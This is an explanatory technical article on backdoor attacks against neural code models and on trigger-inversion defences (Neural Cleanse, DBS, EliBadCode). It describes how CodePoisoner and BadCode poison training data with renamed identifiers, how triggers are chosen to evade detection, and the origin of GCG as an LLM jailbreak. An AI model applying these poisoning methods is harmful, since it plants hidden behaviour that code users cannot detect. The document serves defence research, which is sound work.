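# Trigger inversion for neural code models: recovering and removing backdoors hidden in identifiers and code tokens

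## Neural code models, identifier backdoors and the idea of trigger inversion

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Programmers use such models to flag functions that may contain security flaws, find duplicated code, search code collections and write new code. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model works normally except when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the output the attacker chose. In code, the trigger can be as small as a function name.

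Trigger inversion is a family of defences that try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. The defender searches for a short pattern that pushes many unrelated inputs to the same output, treats it as a likely trigger, and then retrains the model to ignore it. Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers. The search is different for source code because code consists of discrete symbols, and a compiler rejects most arrangements of them.

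### What the models do

Three tasks recur in the research on these backdoors, all of them part of *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a public benchmark for code models.

In defect detection, the model receives one function and labels it defective or non-defective. The usual data set, Devign, holds about 27,400 C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a study of models for code analysis, still uses its standard split of 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 each for validation and testing. The task is hard: *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of about 63% for CodeBERT, a widely used model pre-trained on code. Because errors are this common, a wrong answer on a single function is not evidence of tampering.

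In clone detection, the model takes two pieces of code and predicts whether they do the same thing. Companies use it to find redundant code, plagiarism and copyright infringement. The standard data set is BigCloneBench, which has more than 1.7 million pairs of Java methods. Researchers usually train on a subset of 90,102 pairs.

Code search works differently because its output is a ranking. A developer types a query such as "how to calculate the factorial of a number", and the model ranks code snippets by how well they match. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues explain that the model maps queries and snippets into one vector space and judges each match by how close the snippet is to the query. Training requires pairs of descriptions and code, with programmers' comments used in place of queries. CodeSearchNet, the standard collection, has about 2.3 million such pairs,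 457,461 of them in Python.

The models in these experiments are mostly CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, which are small by current standards. Their developers pre-trained them on large amounts of code, and users then fine-tune them for one task. *One Model, Many Skills* excludes code generation because large language models now tend to beat fine-tuned models at it, but still treats fine-tuning as a viable option for code analysis.

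### Identifiers and tokens

Before any of these models processes a function, a tokenizer splits its text into tokens, the units the model reads. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary (50,265 entries for CodeBERT), and the model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry.

An identifier is the name a programmer gives to a variable, function or type. Programmers invent names freely, so no vocabulary can list them all, and the tokenizer usually has to build an identifier from several tokens. Li and colleagues describe `testo_init` as splitting into pieces such as `testo` and `init`. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce EliBadCode, a trigger-inversion defence for code, in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. They count five tokens in the longer name `testo_initRet` and report that more than 90% of identifiers are at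 most five tokens long.

Identifiers suit an attacker well. Anyone can rename a variable throughout a function without changing what the function computes, and the compiler accepts almost any name. (The freedom has limits: renaming a built-in type or a call to a library breaks the program.)

The splitting also matters to the defender, because a model trained on a whole name may learn to respond to some of its pieces. Li and colleagues encountered this with CodeDetector, their tool for filtering training data, which looks for tokens with an unusually strong and harmful influence on predictions. It returned fragments such as `testo` and `init` but could not reassemble the full trigger. The fragments were enough to catch every sample poisoned by renaming, but CodeDetector also discarded clean samples that contained them, so only 89% of the samples it removed were poisoned.

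### Tying a name to a label: CodePoisoner

Li and colleagues built an attack framework called CodePoisoner. In its simplest form, the attacker renames a small share of the training functions to `testo_init` and labels them "non-defective" whatever the code contains. The attacker needs no access to the model and only has to publish the altered samples where somebody will collect them, for example in a GitHub repository or a doctored copy of a benchmark.

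The victim then trains as usual. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $D$ for the clean data, $D^*$ for the samples chosen for poisoning, $t^*$ for the trigger, $y^*$ for the target label (the output the attacker wants) and $x \oplus t^*$ for the code $x$ with the trigger inserted. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^*}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus t^*),\,y^*\big),$$

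where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean code. The right-hand term rewards answering $y^*$ for a set of functions that have little in common except a name. A rule that attends to the name satisfies it cheaply, and because no clean function carries that name, the rule costs nothing on the left.

The attack works even when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. Li and colleagues tried rates between 1% and 3% and chose 2%, because higher rates made the attack only slightly more effective and began to reduce performance on clean code. For Devign, 2% of the training set is about 437 functions.

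They measure the result with the attack success rate (ASR). Take all test inputs that the backdoored model does not assign to the target label, insert the trigger into each, and count the share that flips:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{inputs that flip to the target label}}{\text{inputs not assigned to it before}}.$$

If a model labels 500 functions defective, and labels 490 of them "non-defective" once they are renamed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. For CodeBERT on defect detection, renaming gave an ASR of 99.8%, while accuracy on clean code fell from 63.07% to 62.79%. On clone detection, where the target label was "non-clone", the ASR was 100% and the score on clean pairs did not fall. Because performance on clean code barely changed, an ordinary test set would not reveal either backdoor.

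The attack renames identifiers so that the poisoned code still follows the rules of the language. An older method, borrowed from attacks on text models, inserts a rare string such as "cf" at a random place in the input. In a check of 500 samples for each method, all the renamed samples compiled and none of the others did. A parser that rejects broken code therefore stops the older attack completely but has no effect on renaming. Ten computer science students also rated renamed functions nearly as natural as clean ones (0.836 against 0.852).

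### Tying a name to a word: BadCode

Code search has no labels to corrupt, so the attacker ties the trigger to a word in the query. In BadCode, the attack from *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, the attacker picks a target word that developers often type, such as "file", and a short trigger token, such as `rb`. The attacker then appends the token to a function or variable name in training snippets whose comments contain the target word. After training, the model ranks any snippet containing the token higher when a query includes the target word. The token does no damage by itself, so the attacker adds it to code that already has a flaw.

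In one example, the query is about whether a given URI (a web-style address) is valid. A snippet with a known denial-of-service vulnerability originally ranks thirteenth, but the backdoored model ranks it first after its variable `IPv6address` is renamed to `IPv6address_sh`.

The choice of token matters more here than in CodePoisoner. Random tokens barely worked, so Sun and colleagues looked for tokens that already occur often in code described by the target word, then removed those that are also frequent for other target words. The remaining tokens are name fragments with a weak natural link to the query, and poisoning strengthens that link.

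The measure here is the average normalized rank (ANR), the mean position of the triggered snippet as a fraction of the whole list:

$$\text{ANR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{\text{Rank}(Q_i,s')}{|S|},$$

with $Q$ the set of queries, $s'$ the snippet with the trigger and $|S|$ the length of the list. Suppose the list has 200 snippets and the triggered one comes 10th, 20th and 30th for three queries. The fractions are 5%, 10% and 15%, and the ANR is 10%. Low values mean that the attack works. The experiments start from snippets in the middle of the list, so a value near 50% means that the trigger does nothing.

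BadCode moved triggered snippets from an average position 47.36% of the way down the results list in clean models to 11.13%. The threat this poses depends on the length of the list, since 11% of a thousand candidates is still position 110, which few developers reach. Only 1.58% of the snippets climbed from the middle into the top five. The attack is much more dangerous for code that already ranks fairly high. When triggered snippets started in 11th place, 78.75% entered the top ten.

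BadCode is also hard to spot by eye. Six undergraduates tried to pick out poisoned snippets after a short introduction to backdoors in images or text. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.35 and 0.46 for BadCode, compared with 0.87 to 0.98 for an earlier attack that inserts lines of useless logging code.

A poisoning rate of 2% is well supported for the two classification tasks but less so for code search. The BadCode experiments poisoned roughly 5 to 12% of the training data, depending on the target word, and the attack weakened quickly at lower rates. For "file", the ANR rose from 10.42% at a rate of 6.2% to 31.61% at 1.6%. The later EliBadCode experiments used 2% for every task, yet Sun and colleagues report an ANR of 10.56% there for BadCode on CodeBERT, with `rb` as the trigger. Different fine-tuning settings may explain the difference.

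A third attack, AFRAIDOOR, computes its names from the model's gradients instead of fixing one in advance.

### What the defender has and lacks

The EliBadCode paper makes assumptions about the defender that most of this research shares. The defender is a user with a third-party model, either trained by an outside contractor or downloaded from a site such as Hugging Face. The user has full access to the model, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. They also have a few clean samples (30 per class in the EliBadCode experiments), but they do not know the trigger, the target label, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

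The user of a downloaded model can't rely on several other defences to check it for a backdoor. CodeDetector needs the poisoned training set, which the user never receives. Filters that inspect incoming code for odd tokens can act only once somebody sends a triggered input, so they can't show beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

### The inversion loss

With only the model and some clean code, the defender can still ask of each possible output how easily one fixed pattern brings it about. For a label $y$ and a candidate trigger $t$, the inversion loss is the average loss of predicting $y$ on clean inputs after inserting $t$:

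$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t,y)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x\oplus t),\,y\big).$$

Here $D'$ is the defender's small clean set and $\theta^*$ are the weights of the suspect model. Inversion keeps these weights fixed and searches for a trigger, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights on fixed data.

For classification, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. For example, one candidate name might raise the probability of "non-defective" to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 on three functions that the model otherwise classifies as defective. The losses are then 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05, which average 0.13. Another name that yields probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 has an average loss of 1.11. The search keeps the name with the lower average loss and tries to improve on it. Averaging is essential because it favours patterns that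 work on many functions over one that happens to work on a single function.

The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the best losses. If one label has a far lower loss than the rest, the defender takes it as the target label and the pattern found for it as the inverted trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still defines inversion by essentially this loss. In code search, any word might be the target, so the defender has no short list of labels to try and must search for the target word as well as the trigger.

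Why should the true target be the easiest label to reach? The argument goes back to 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, moving every input to label $A$ means overcoming whatever evidence each input holds for its own label, and that evidence differs from one input to the next. Poisoning adds a direction in which a single small change outweighs all of it. If $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ is the smallest change that moves all inputs to label $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of a trigger for label $t$, then

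$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs, because the trigger is such a change. The right-hand inequality is an expectation about how models behave, and the method depends on it. It fails if another label is also easy to reach. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are input changes that fool a model even without a planted backdoor, and these can lower the inversion loss just as the planted trigger does.

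### Neural Cleanse

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, name Neural Cleanse as the first trigger-inversion method. It represents a trigger by two arrays: a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta,$$

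so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and values in between blend the two. For each label $y$, gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\ell\big(y,\,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|,$$

where $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values. That penalty is needed because a large enough patch can turn any image into anything. The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip.

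The outcome is one mask size per label, and the remaining job is to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median, and define for each size $x$ an anomaly index:

$$\frac{|x-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. The defender flags a label as infected if its mask size is below the median and its index is above 2. Suppose five labels have mask sizes of 15, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The median is 80, the distances from it are 65, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 65 / 14.826, or about 4.4, so the defender flags its label.

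The highest index was above 3 in all six infected image models, which had between 10 and 2,622 labels, and below 2 in the matching clean models. The method was less exact about which labels were infected. In one face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the infected label along with 23 uninfected ones.

The recovered triggers each changed the model's prediction on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not copies of the originals. For models poisoned with a small white square, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and was usually somewhat smaller. For two other models, poisoned by an attack that tunes its trigger to particular neurons, the recovered mask was in a different part of the image and far smaller than the original, 311 against 3,481 in one case. The search returns the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which the attacker had no reason to use.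 Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in later image methods, even when they compared the triggers by the model's internal features instead of by pixels.

The anomaly index cannot detect backdoors in models for code tasks with only two labels, such as defect detection and clone detection. With two labels, both values lie equally far from their median, so the MAD equals that distance and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, argue more generally that so few values are not enough to estimate what is normal. Their method judges each label alone. It finds the smallest change that flips the model's prediction for one sample and checks how often the same change flips the prediction for other samples of that class. A rate above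 one half indicates a backdoor. They tested this on images, where a small change is easy to define.

### Why a pixel can be nudged and a token cannot

Gradient descent relies on small steps. If a pixel has brightness 0.50, the defender can use the gradient to estimate whether 0.51 would lower the loss, and by how much. The image with 0.51 is still an image, so the defender takes the step and computes a new gradient. Thousands of such steps produce a trigger. The same descent also determines the trigger's size, because it can gradually lower a pixel's mask value to zero, which removes that pixel from the trigger.

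Tokens are discrete, so a defender cannot change one by a small amount. A token's number is only its position in the vocabulary, and entry 4,118 need not resemble entry 4,117. The model turns each token into an embedding vector, and the defender can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient normally reaches a point that matches no token, so no programmer could type it. The nearest real token may be far away, and the gradient describes the loss only near the point where the defender computed it.

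Trigger length poses the same difficulty, because a trigger cannot shrink gradually from three tokens to two. The EliBadCode paper notes that there is no simple differentiable way to determine the length of a trigger in discrete input. Neural Cleanse holds the success rate fixed and compares trigger sizes across labels, whereas for code the defender has to choose the number of tokens beforehand and compare the losses.

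## A text method applied to code: DBS

Tokens are discrete, but a defender can make small changes to the weights in a mixture of them. PICCOLO and DBS, both published in 2022 by overlapping teams at Purdue and Rutgers universities, use this idea to search for triggers in text models. They made inversion workable for triggers that span several tokens, where earlier searches had handled single characters and simple words. DBS matters more for code because the EliBadCode team later ran it on backdoored code models to compare it with their own method.

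### Mixing tokens

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, the paper that introduces DBS, fill each trigger position not with one token's embedding but with a weighted average of every embedding in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary holds tokens $c_1,\dots,c_p$ with embeddings $e(c_1),\dots,e(c_p)$, then trigger position $i$ holds

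$$v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}.$$

The search can raise or lower the weights $w_{ij}$ freely. The right-hand formula, called the softmax, turns them into shares $\alpha_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to 1. (The temperature $\lambda$ can stay at 1 for now.) The inversion loss now varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent works as it does for pixels. A real token has one share equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. DBS uses ten trigger positions by default, so with CodeBERT's vocabulary it adjusts about half a million weights.

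The difficulty is that the model has only processed real tokens. Its training doesn't determine how it responds to a blend of thousands of them, and many blends happen to give a very low loss.

As a toy example, suppose that embeddings have just two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss for the target label is $3x^2$. The token `get` lies at $(-1,0)$, `tmp` at $(1,0)$ and the real trigger, `rb`, at $(0,1)$. `get` and `tmp` each have a loss of 3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of the target label, while `rb` has a loss of 0. But an equal mixture of `get` and `tmp` lies at $(0,0)$, where the loss is also 0, so gradient descent may well stop there instead of at `rb`. The defender then has to round the mixture to a token that a programmer could type, and choosing either `get` or `tmp` brings the loss back up to 3.

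Real models behave similarly. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) describes a sentiment classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". A search directly over embeddings found a vector that flipped all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of only 25%. An older method that mixes tokens also failed to recover the trigger. The tokenizer splits "immensity" into `im`, `men` and `sity`, but the method returned `im`, `van` and `duty`, with an ASR of 70%. All three positions had drifted towards the same few tokens because the method did not require neighbouring positions to form a word.

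PICCOLO therefore mixes whole words from a list of about 7,000 common ones. Each word is stored with its tokens in order, so `im`, `men` and `sity` can only gain weight together. On one set of test models, using single tokens instead lowered detection accuracy from 0.907 to 0.819.

PICCOLO also doesn't need to recover the complete trigger. It takes the most likely words from the search and trains a linear classifier to detect whether a given word is present from the model's internal representation of a sentence. If the features used to detect the word are largely the same as those that determine the label, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

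Neither device suits identifiers well. A list of common words won't contain an invented name such as `testo_init`. A few suspicious words may be enough reason to reject a model, but a defender who wants to repair it needs a pattern that activates the backdoor. DBS works only with single tokens and tries to recover such a pattern.

### Temperature and backtracking

DBS drives each mixture towards one token by lowering the temperature $\lambda$. For three tokens with weights 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at $\lambda=1$, and 98%, 2% and almost 0% at $\lambda=0.25$.

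Shen and colleagues start at a high temperature, where the loss is smooth, and lower it in steps. If the search started at a low temperature, it would be close to a search over single tokens. The loss would change abruptly, and gradient descent would get stuck on valid tokens that don't activate the backdoor.

Cooling also exposes false solutions. In the toy example, suppose the weight for `get` is 0.2 higher than the weight for `tmp`, and `rb` has a negligible share. At $\lambda=1$, the mixture is 55% `get` and 45% `tmp`, with a loss of 0.03. At $\lambda=1/8$, the same weights give 83% and 17%, and the loss rises to 1.3. Further updates may restore the balance, but the margin for error shrinks with every step. By contrast, the loss of a mixture of mostly `rb` stays near zero as the other tokens disappear.

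The attacker trained the model until the trigger produced the target label with very little loss, so the defender knows that a search that settles at a high loss has gone wrong. In most other optimization problems, nobody can tell whether a low point is the lowest one.

At regular intervals, DBS compares the loss with a fixed bound. If the loss is below the bound, DBS halves the temperature $\lambda$. If not, it multiplies $\lambda$ by five (from 0.25 to 1.25, for instance), up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the weights to move the search elsewhere. DBS accepts a trigger only if every position has settled on a single token and the loss is still below the bound.

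Shen and colleagues tested DBS mainly on text models from TrojAI, a US government competition to detect backdoored models. DBS classified 90.5% to 97.5% of the models correctly, depending on the task and data set. In a smaller test with 40 models per task, accuracy fell to about 60% when the temperature stayed fixed, mostly because the search found low-loss mixtures in clean models too. Without backtracking, accuracy was 85% to 90%, and the errors were mainly missed backdoors. Retraining 60 backdoored models on the inverted triggers reduced the average ASR in each task from at least 95.7% to at most 9.1%.

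An attacker can weaken the clue DBS relies on by stopping training on the trigger once its loss falls to a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.5, detection accuracy was 80 to 85% and the attack success rate was 79 to 85%. A floor of 1 lowered detection accuracy to 55 to 65%, not far above chance, but the attack worked only about half the time.

The text experiments with DBS also used resources that the user of a downloaded code model would lack. Shen and colleagues used models they already knew to be clean or backdoored to set the threshold for calling a model backdoored. For sentiment analysis, they also used a clean model during the search to exclude words that are positive or negative on their own.

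### What DBS recovered from code models

In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion*, the first version of the EliBadCode paper, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran DBS on models backdoored with CodePoisoner (trigger `testo_init`) and BadCode (trigger `rb`). They then retrained each model to ignore whatever DBS had found. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining.

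| Attack and task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defect detection | 100% → 100% | 98.64% → 98.13% | 98.48% → 98.33% |
| CodePoisoner, clone detection | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| BadCode, defect detection | 99.52% → 32.59% | 99.92% → 60.80% | 99.84% → 45.74% |
| BadCode, clone detection | 100% → 53.20% | 100% → 87.73% | 100% → 50.10% |

DBS did not help against CodePoisoner but partly worked against BadCode. A control experiment in the 2025 version of the paper supports this. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean code alone, without inverted triggers. CodePoisoner's ASR was then 92 to 99%, in most cases slightly lower than with DBS. BadCode's ASR was 96 to 98%, so most of the reduction in the table must come from the triggers that DBS found.

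The 2025 version uses harsher wording. It says, when discussing CodePoisoner, that DBS has "almost no effect" in 27 models. That total covers all three attacks in the study and includes nine code-search models on which DBS never ran. Elsewhere, it rates DBS equal to AttDef on attacks such as BadCode and calls DBS the best of the existing methods it tested. AttDef is a defence that masks suspicious tokens in the input.

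Sun and colleagues conclude that single-token triggers are easier to invert than longer ones but harder to unlearn completely. The claim about inversion fits the "immensity" example, where the search could not assemble the pieces of one word. The claim about unlearning is less convincing, because EliBadCode reduced the ASR of the same BadCode backdoors to between 2% and 8%. An imprecise trigger from DBS would explain the ASR left after unlearning with that trigger just as well.

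The team also compared the inverted triggers with `testo_init` directly, using edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another) and BLEU (a machine translation score that measures overlap from 0 to 100). DBS's triggers had an edit distance of 19 on defect detection and 14 on clone detection, with BLEU scores of 9.27 and 8.20. Since `testo_init` has only ten characters, a distance of 19 means DBS returned a string at least 19 characters long.

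Some of that distance comes from trigger length, because DBS fills ten positions by default and has no step for discarding tokens that contribute nothing. EliBadCode has such a step. Without it, EliBadCode's triggers were 16 and 14 edits away, no closer than those from DBS on clone detection, but their BLEU scores were still clearly higher, at 19.62 and 23.30. The ASR after retraining is better evidence of failure than edit distance or BLEU, since a trigger can differ from the original and still activate the backdoor.

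DBS also flagged clean models. In a test on 24 code models, Sun and colleagues report a false positive rate of 50% for DBS and 0% for EliBadCode. Only six of the models were clean, so DBS made three mistakes, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 12% to 88%. DBS can therefore raise false alarms on code, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. Some alarms may also reflect patterns in clean models that behave like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an unpoisoned sentiment model whose prediction flips on 90% of test reviews when the word "tomatoes" is added.

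A false alarm did little damage in these experiments. Retraining clean defect detectors on the patterns DBS had returned lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, and clone detectors improved slightly, probably because of the extra training.

DBS could not scan code search models because it runs a separate trigger search for each possible target. At 100 seconds per search, roughly half the time DBS needed to scan a two-label sentiment model, trying every entry in CodeBERT's vocabulary as the target query word would take 58 days, not counting target words made of several tokens. This limit may come more from DBS as published than from the idea of mixing tokens, since a defender could in principle represent the target query word as a second mixture and search for it and the trigger together. Sun and colleagues made a comparable change to EliBadCode's search but not to DBS.

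All of these results come from the team behind the competing method, and no independent run of DBS on code models seems to have been published. The comparison was also not entirely even. According to the 2024 version, DBS ran with its original parameters, which Shen and colleagues had chosen for text, whereas Sun and colleagues chose EliBadCode's settings through experiments on code models. Better settings might have helped DBS, but they seem unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one on CodePoisoner. When Chen and colleagues needed an inversion method for code in 2026, they used EliBadCode's search.

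Sun and colleagues tried to adapt DBS to code by restricting its vocabulary to tokens that can legally form part of an identifier, which for Java leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's 50,265 entries. They report that the results were unsatisfactory, even though the restriction removed brackets and operators from the search. They attribute this to the smaller vocabulary, which they say creates more local optima when the search runs over mixtures of tokens.

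Filtering out tokens that could never be part of the trigger may leave the search stuck, because such a token may still offer a way to lower the loss from a bad mixture. But filtering also eliminates many misleading mixtures, and neither version of the paper gives figures showing which effect is larger. The same filter is indispensable to EliBadCode, which uses gradients only to suggest replacements and then measures the loss on real tokens.

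## EliBadCode: searching for the trigger among legal identifiers

EliBadCode starts with five random tokens, puts them into clean functions in place of an identifier, and swaps one token at a time to make the model more confident in the label under test. Every candidate is a sequence of real tokens, so the search can't produce the low-loss token mixtures that misled DBS. The number of possible sequences makes the search difficult, so Sun and colleagues reduce that number using the programming language's naming rules. They also choose the place in each function where an ordinary adversarial perturbation is least likely to work. After the search, they drop tokens that contribute nothing, which they call trigger anchoring.

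In the 2024 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues left out one step at a time and repeated the search on a CodeBERT defect detector with the planted trigger `testo_init`. An epoch in this table appears to be one round of swaps.

| Version | ASR after retraining | Accuracy | Epochs needed | Edits from `testo_init` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24% | 62.57% | 25 | 6 |
| No vocabulary filter | 100% | 63.73% | – | 9 |
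| No choice of position | 0.24% | 62.57% | 52 | 6 |
| No trigger anchoring | 0.08% | 60.98% | 25 | 15 |

These results cover one model, one task and one attack, with a single figure for each version.

### Filtering the vocabulary

Java identifiers consist of letters, digits, `$` and `_`, and cannot start with a digit. Sun and colleagues remove every token that breaks these rules, the same filter they tried on DBS. For CodeBERT and a trigger of five tokens, the number of possible sequences falls from

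$$50{,}265^5\approx 3.2\times 10^{23}\quad\text{to}\quad 15{,}838^5\approx 10^{21},$$

a 322-fold reduction. Other languages get their own rules.

The filter relies only on rules that a compiler enforces. An attacker can ignore a style convention such as camelCase, but a name with a bracket in it causes a syntax error, and training sets usually exclude code that doesn't compile. Sun and colleagues point out that even obfuscated code has to follow these rules.

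Without the filter, the search found nothing useful, and the ASR stayed at 100% after retraining. The team attributes this to the larger search space, but that can't be the whole explanation. The filter still leaves 10²¹ sequences, which is far too many to try, and EliBadCode tests only about 6,400 for each label.

The filter probably matters more for how the search picks candidates. At each position, EliBadCode considers only the 64 tokens ranked highest by gradient, and more than two thirds of the full vocabulary is illegal in a Java identifier. If illegal tokens look as promising as legal ones on average, a useful token that ranks 50th among the legal ones would rank about 159th without the filter, too low to be considered. Brackets and operators may also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, since they alter how the surrounding code reads.

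Checking tokens one by one does not guarantee a legal name. The published algorithm draws all five tokens from the same filtered vocabulary, but Java has a stricter rule for the first character of a name than for the others. A token such as `64` can appear in the middle of a name but not at the beginning, so the filter must either exclude it everywhere or allow some illegal names. Reserved words such as `int` contain only legal characters but can't be names on their own. A final check on the complete name would solve both problems.

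### Choosing where to insert the candidate

The search may return an adversarial perturbation instead of the planted trigger, and the two are hard to tell apart. The 2025 version of the paper describes a planted trigger as a special kind of adversarial perturbation. It differs from other perturbations in its origin, which the defender can't observe, so Sun and colleagues looked for a difference in how the two behave.

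The researchers took a defective function and a defect detector with the `testo_init` backdoor. Using the same search method as EliBadCode, they found a perturbation, `evalCodeoOpenraught`, that made the model label the function non-defective when substituted for its first identifier. They then tried both names at every identifier position. `testo_init` flipped the prediction at all of them, although CodePoisoner had planted it only as a function name. `evalCodeoOpenraught` worked only at some positions, including the first, third and eighth.

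The comparison favours the planted trigger because training tied `testo_init` to the target label in hundreds of functions, while the team optimized the perturbation for one position in one function. A perturbation optimized on 30 functions at once, as in a real inversion, might depend less on its position.

To find suitable positions, EliBadCode replaces each identifier in turn with a special token for unknown text and measures how much the loss for the correct label changes. If $x^{(i)}$ is the function with its $i$-th identifier masked, the sensitivity of that position is

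$$d_i=\Big|\,\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x^{(i)}),y\big)\Big|.$$

Suppose a function has a loss of 0.40. Masking the function name raises it to 0.95, masking the variable `buf` raises it to 0.62, and masking `ret` raises it to 0.41. The sensitivities are 0.55, 0.22 and 0.01, so EliBadCode replaces `ret` with its candidates. It makes this choice separately for each function.

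The reasoning is that a perturbation works only at a position the model attends to, while a planted trigger attracts attention wherever it appears. The evidence for the claim about perturbations is mixed, because in the test function the first, second and eighth positions were sensitive to masking, but the perturbation worked at the first, third and eighth.

The position of the candidate triggers in the code affected the speed of the search. At the least sensitive positions, the search found an effective trigger in 25 epochs. It took longer at more sensitive positions, and at some it found no effective trigger in 100 epochs. Without the step that chooses a position, the search took 52 epochs but ended with the same accuracy, attack success rate and edit distance, so it probably found the same trigger.

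In that experiment, choosing the position saved time but did not improve the result. It could matter more when the search is slower. On CodeT5, 50 iterations were too few for some attacks even with well-chosen positions. If skipping the position choice doubled the time there too, the search could need more than the 100 iterations that EliBadCode allows.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the assumption that a planted trigger works everywhere. For example, they could add training functions in which `testo_init` is a variable name and the label is correct, so that the model learns to react to that name only when it is the function name. A search that inserts candidates at other positions could then miss the backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade EliBadCode, but that attack only makes the trigger longer.

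### Swapping one token at a time

EliBadCode uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to search for tokens that push clean functions towards one label. Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023 as an attack on large language models. They used it to find a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request.

GCG represents each trigger position by a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. DBS would let these entries take values in between. GCG computes a gradient for them too, but only to estimate how the loss would change if the 1 moved to another token. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then replacing the current token $t_i$ with $c$ should change the loss by roughly

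$$\big(e(c)-e(t_i)\big)\cdot g_i.$$

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position.

The estimate is often poor because tokens lie far apart. In the toy example used for DBS, the loss is $3x^2$, and `get`, `tmp` and the real trigger `rb` lie at $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At `get`, the loss is 3 and the gradient is $(-6,0)$. The formula predicts that switching to `tmp` will lower the loss by 12 and that switching to `rb` will lower it by 6. Both predictions are impossible, since the loss cannot fall below zero, and they rank the two tokens in the wrong order. The real loss stays at 3 for `tmp` and drops to 0 for `rb`. GCG avoids the mistake if it tests both tokens, because it chooses between candidates by their measured loss.

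Each iteration of EliBadCode's search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at all five trigger positions, using the clean functions with the current trigger inserted.
2. For each position, list the 64 tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make 64 copies of the trigger. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Insert each copy into the clean functions, measure the loss, and keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new trigger.

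The search repeats these steps 100 times for each label.

Five positions with 64 alternatives each give 320 possible swaps, of which an iteration tries at most 64. The chance that it tries one particular swap is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{320}\right)^{64}\approx 18\%.$$

If the right token stays on its list, the search takes five or six iterations on average to try it, and has about a 99% chance of trying it within 25. This is consistent with the 25 epochs the full method needed, although the lists change whenever the trigger does.

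By the same calculation, shortening the lists to 32 tokens raises the chance of trying a particular swap to 33%, but makes the right token more likely to be missing from its list. Lengthening them to 128 lowers the chance to under 10%. Keeping the lists at 64 and making 128 copies instead of 64 also gives a 33% chance, but doubles the number of model evaluations. Sun and colleagues varied the list size and the number of copies separately, keeping the other at 64, and found that 64 for both gave the best results for the least time.

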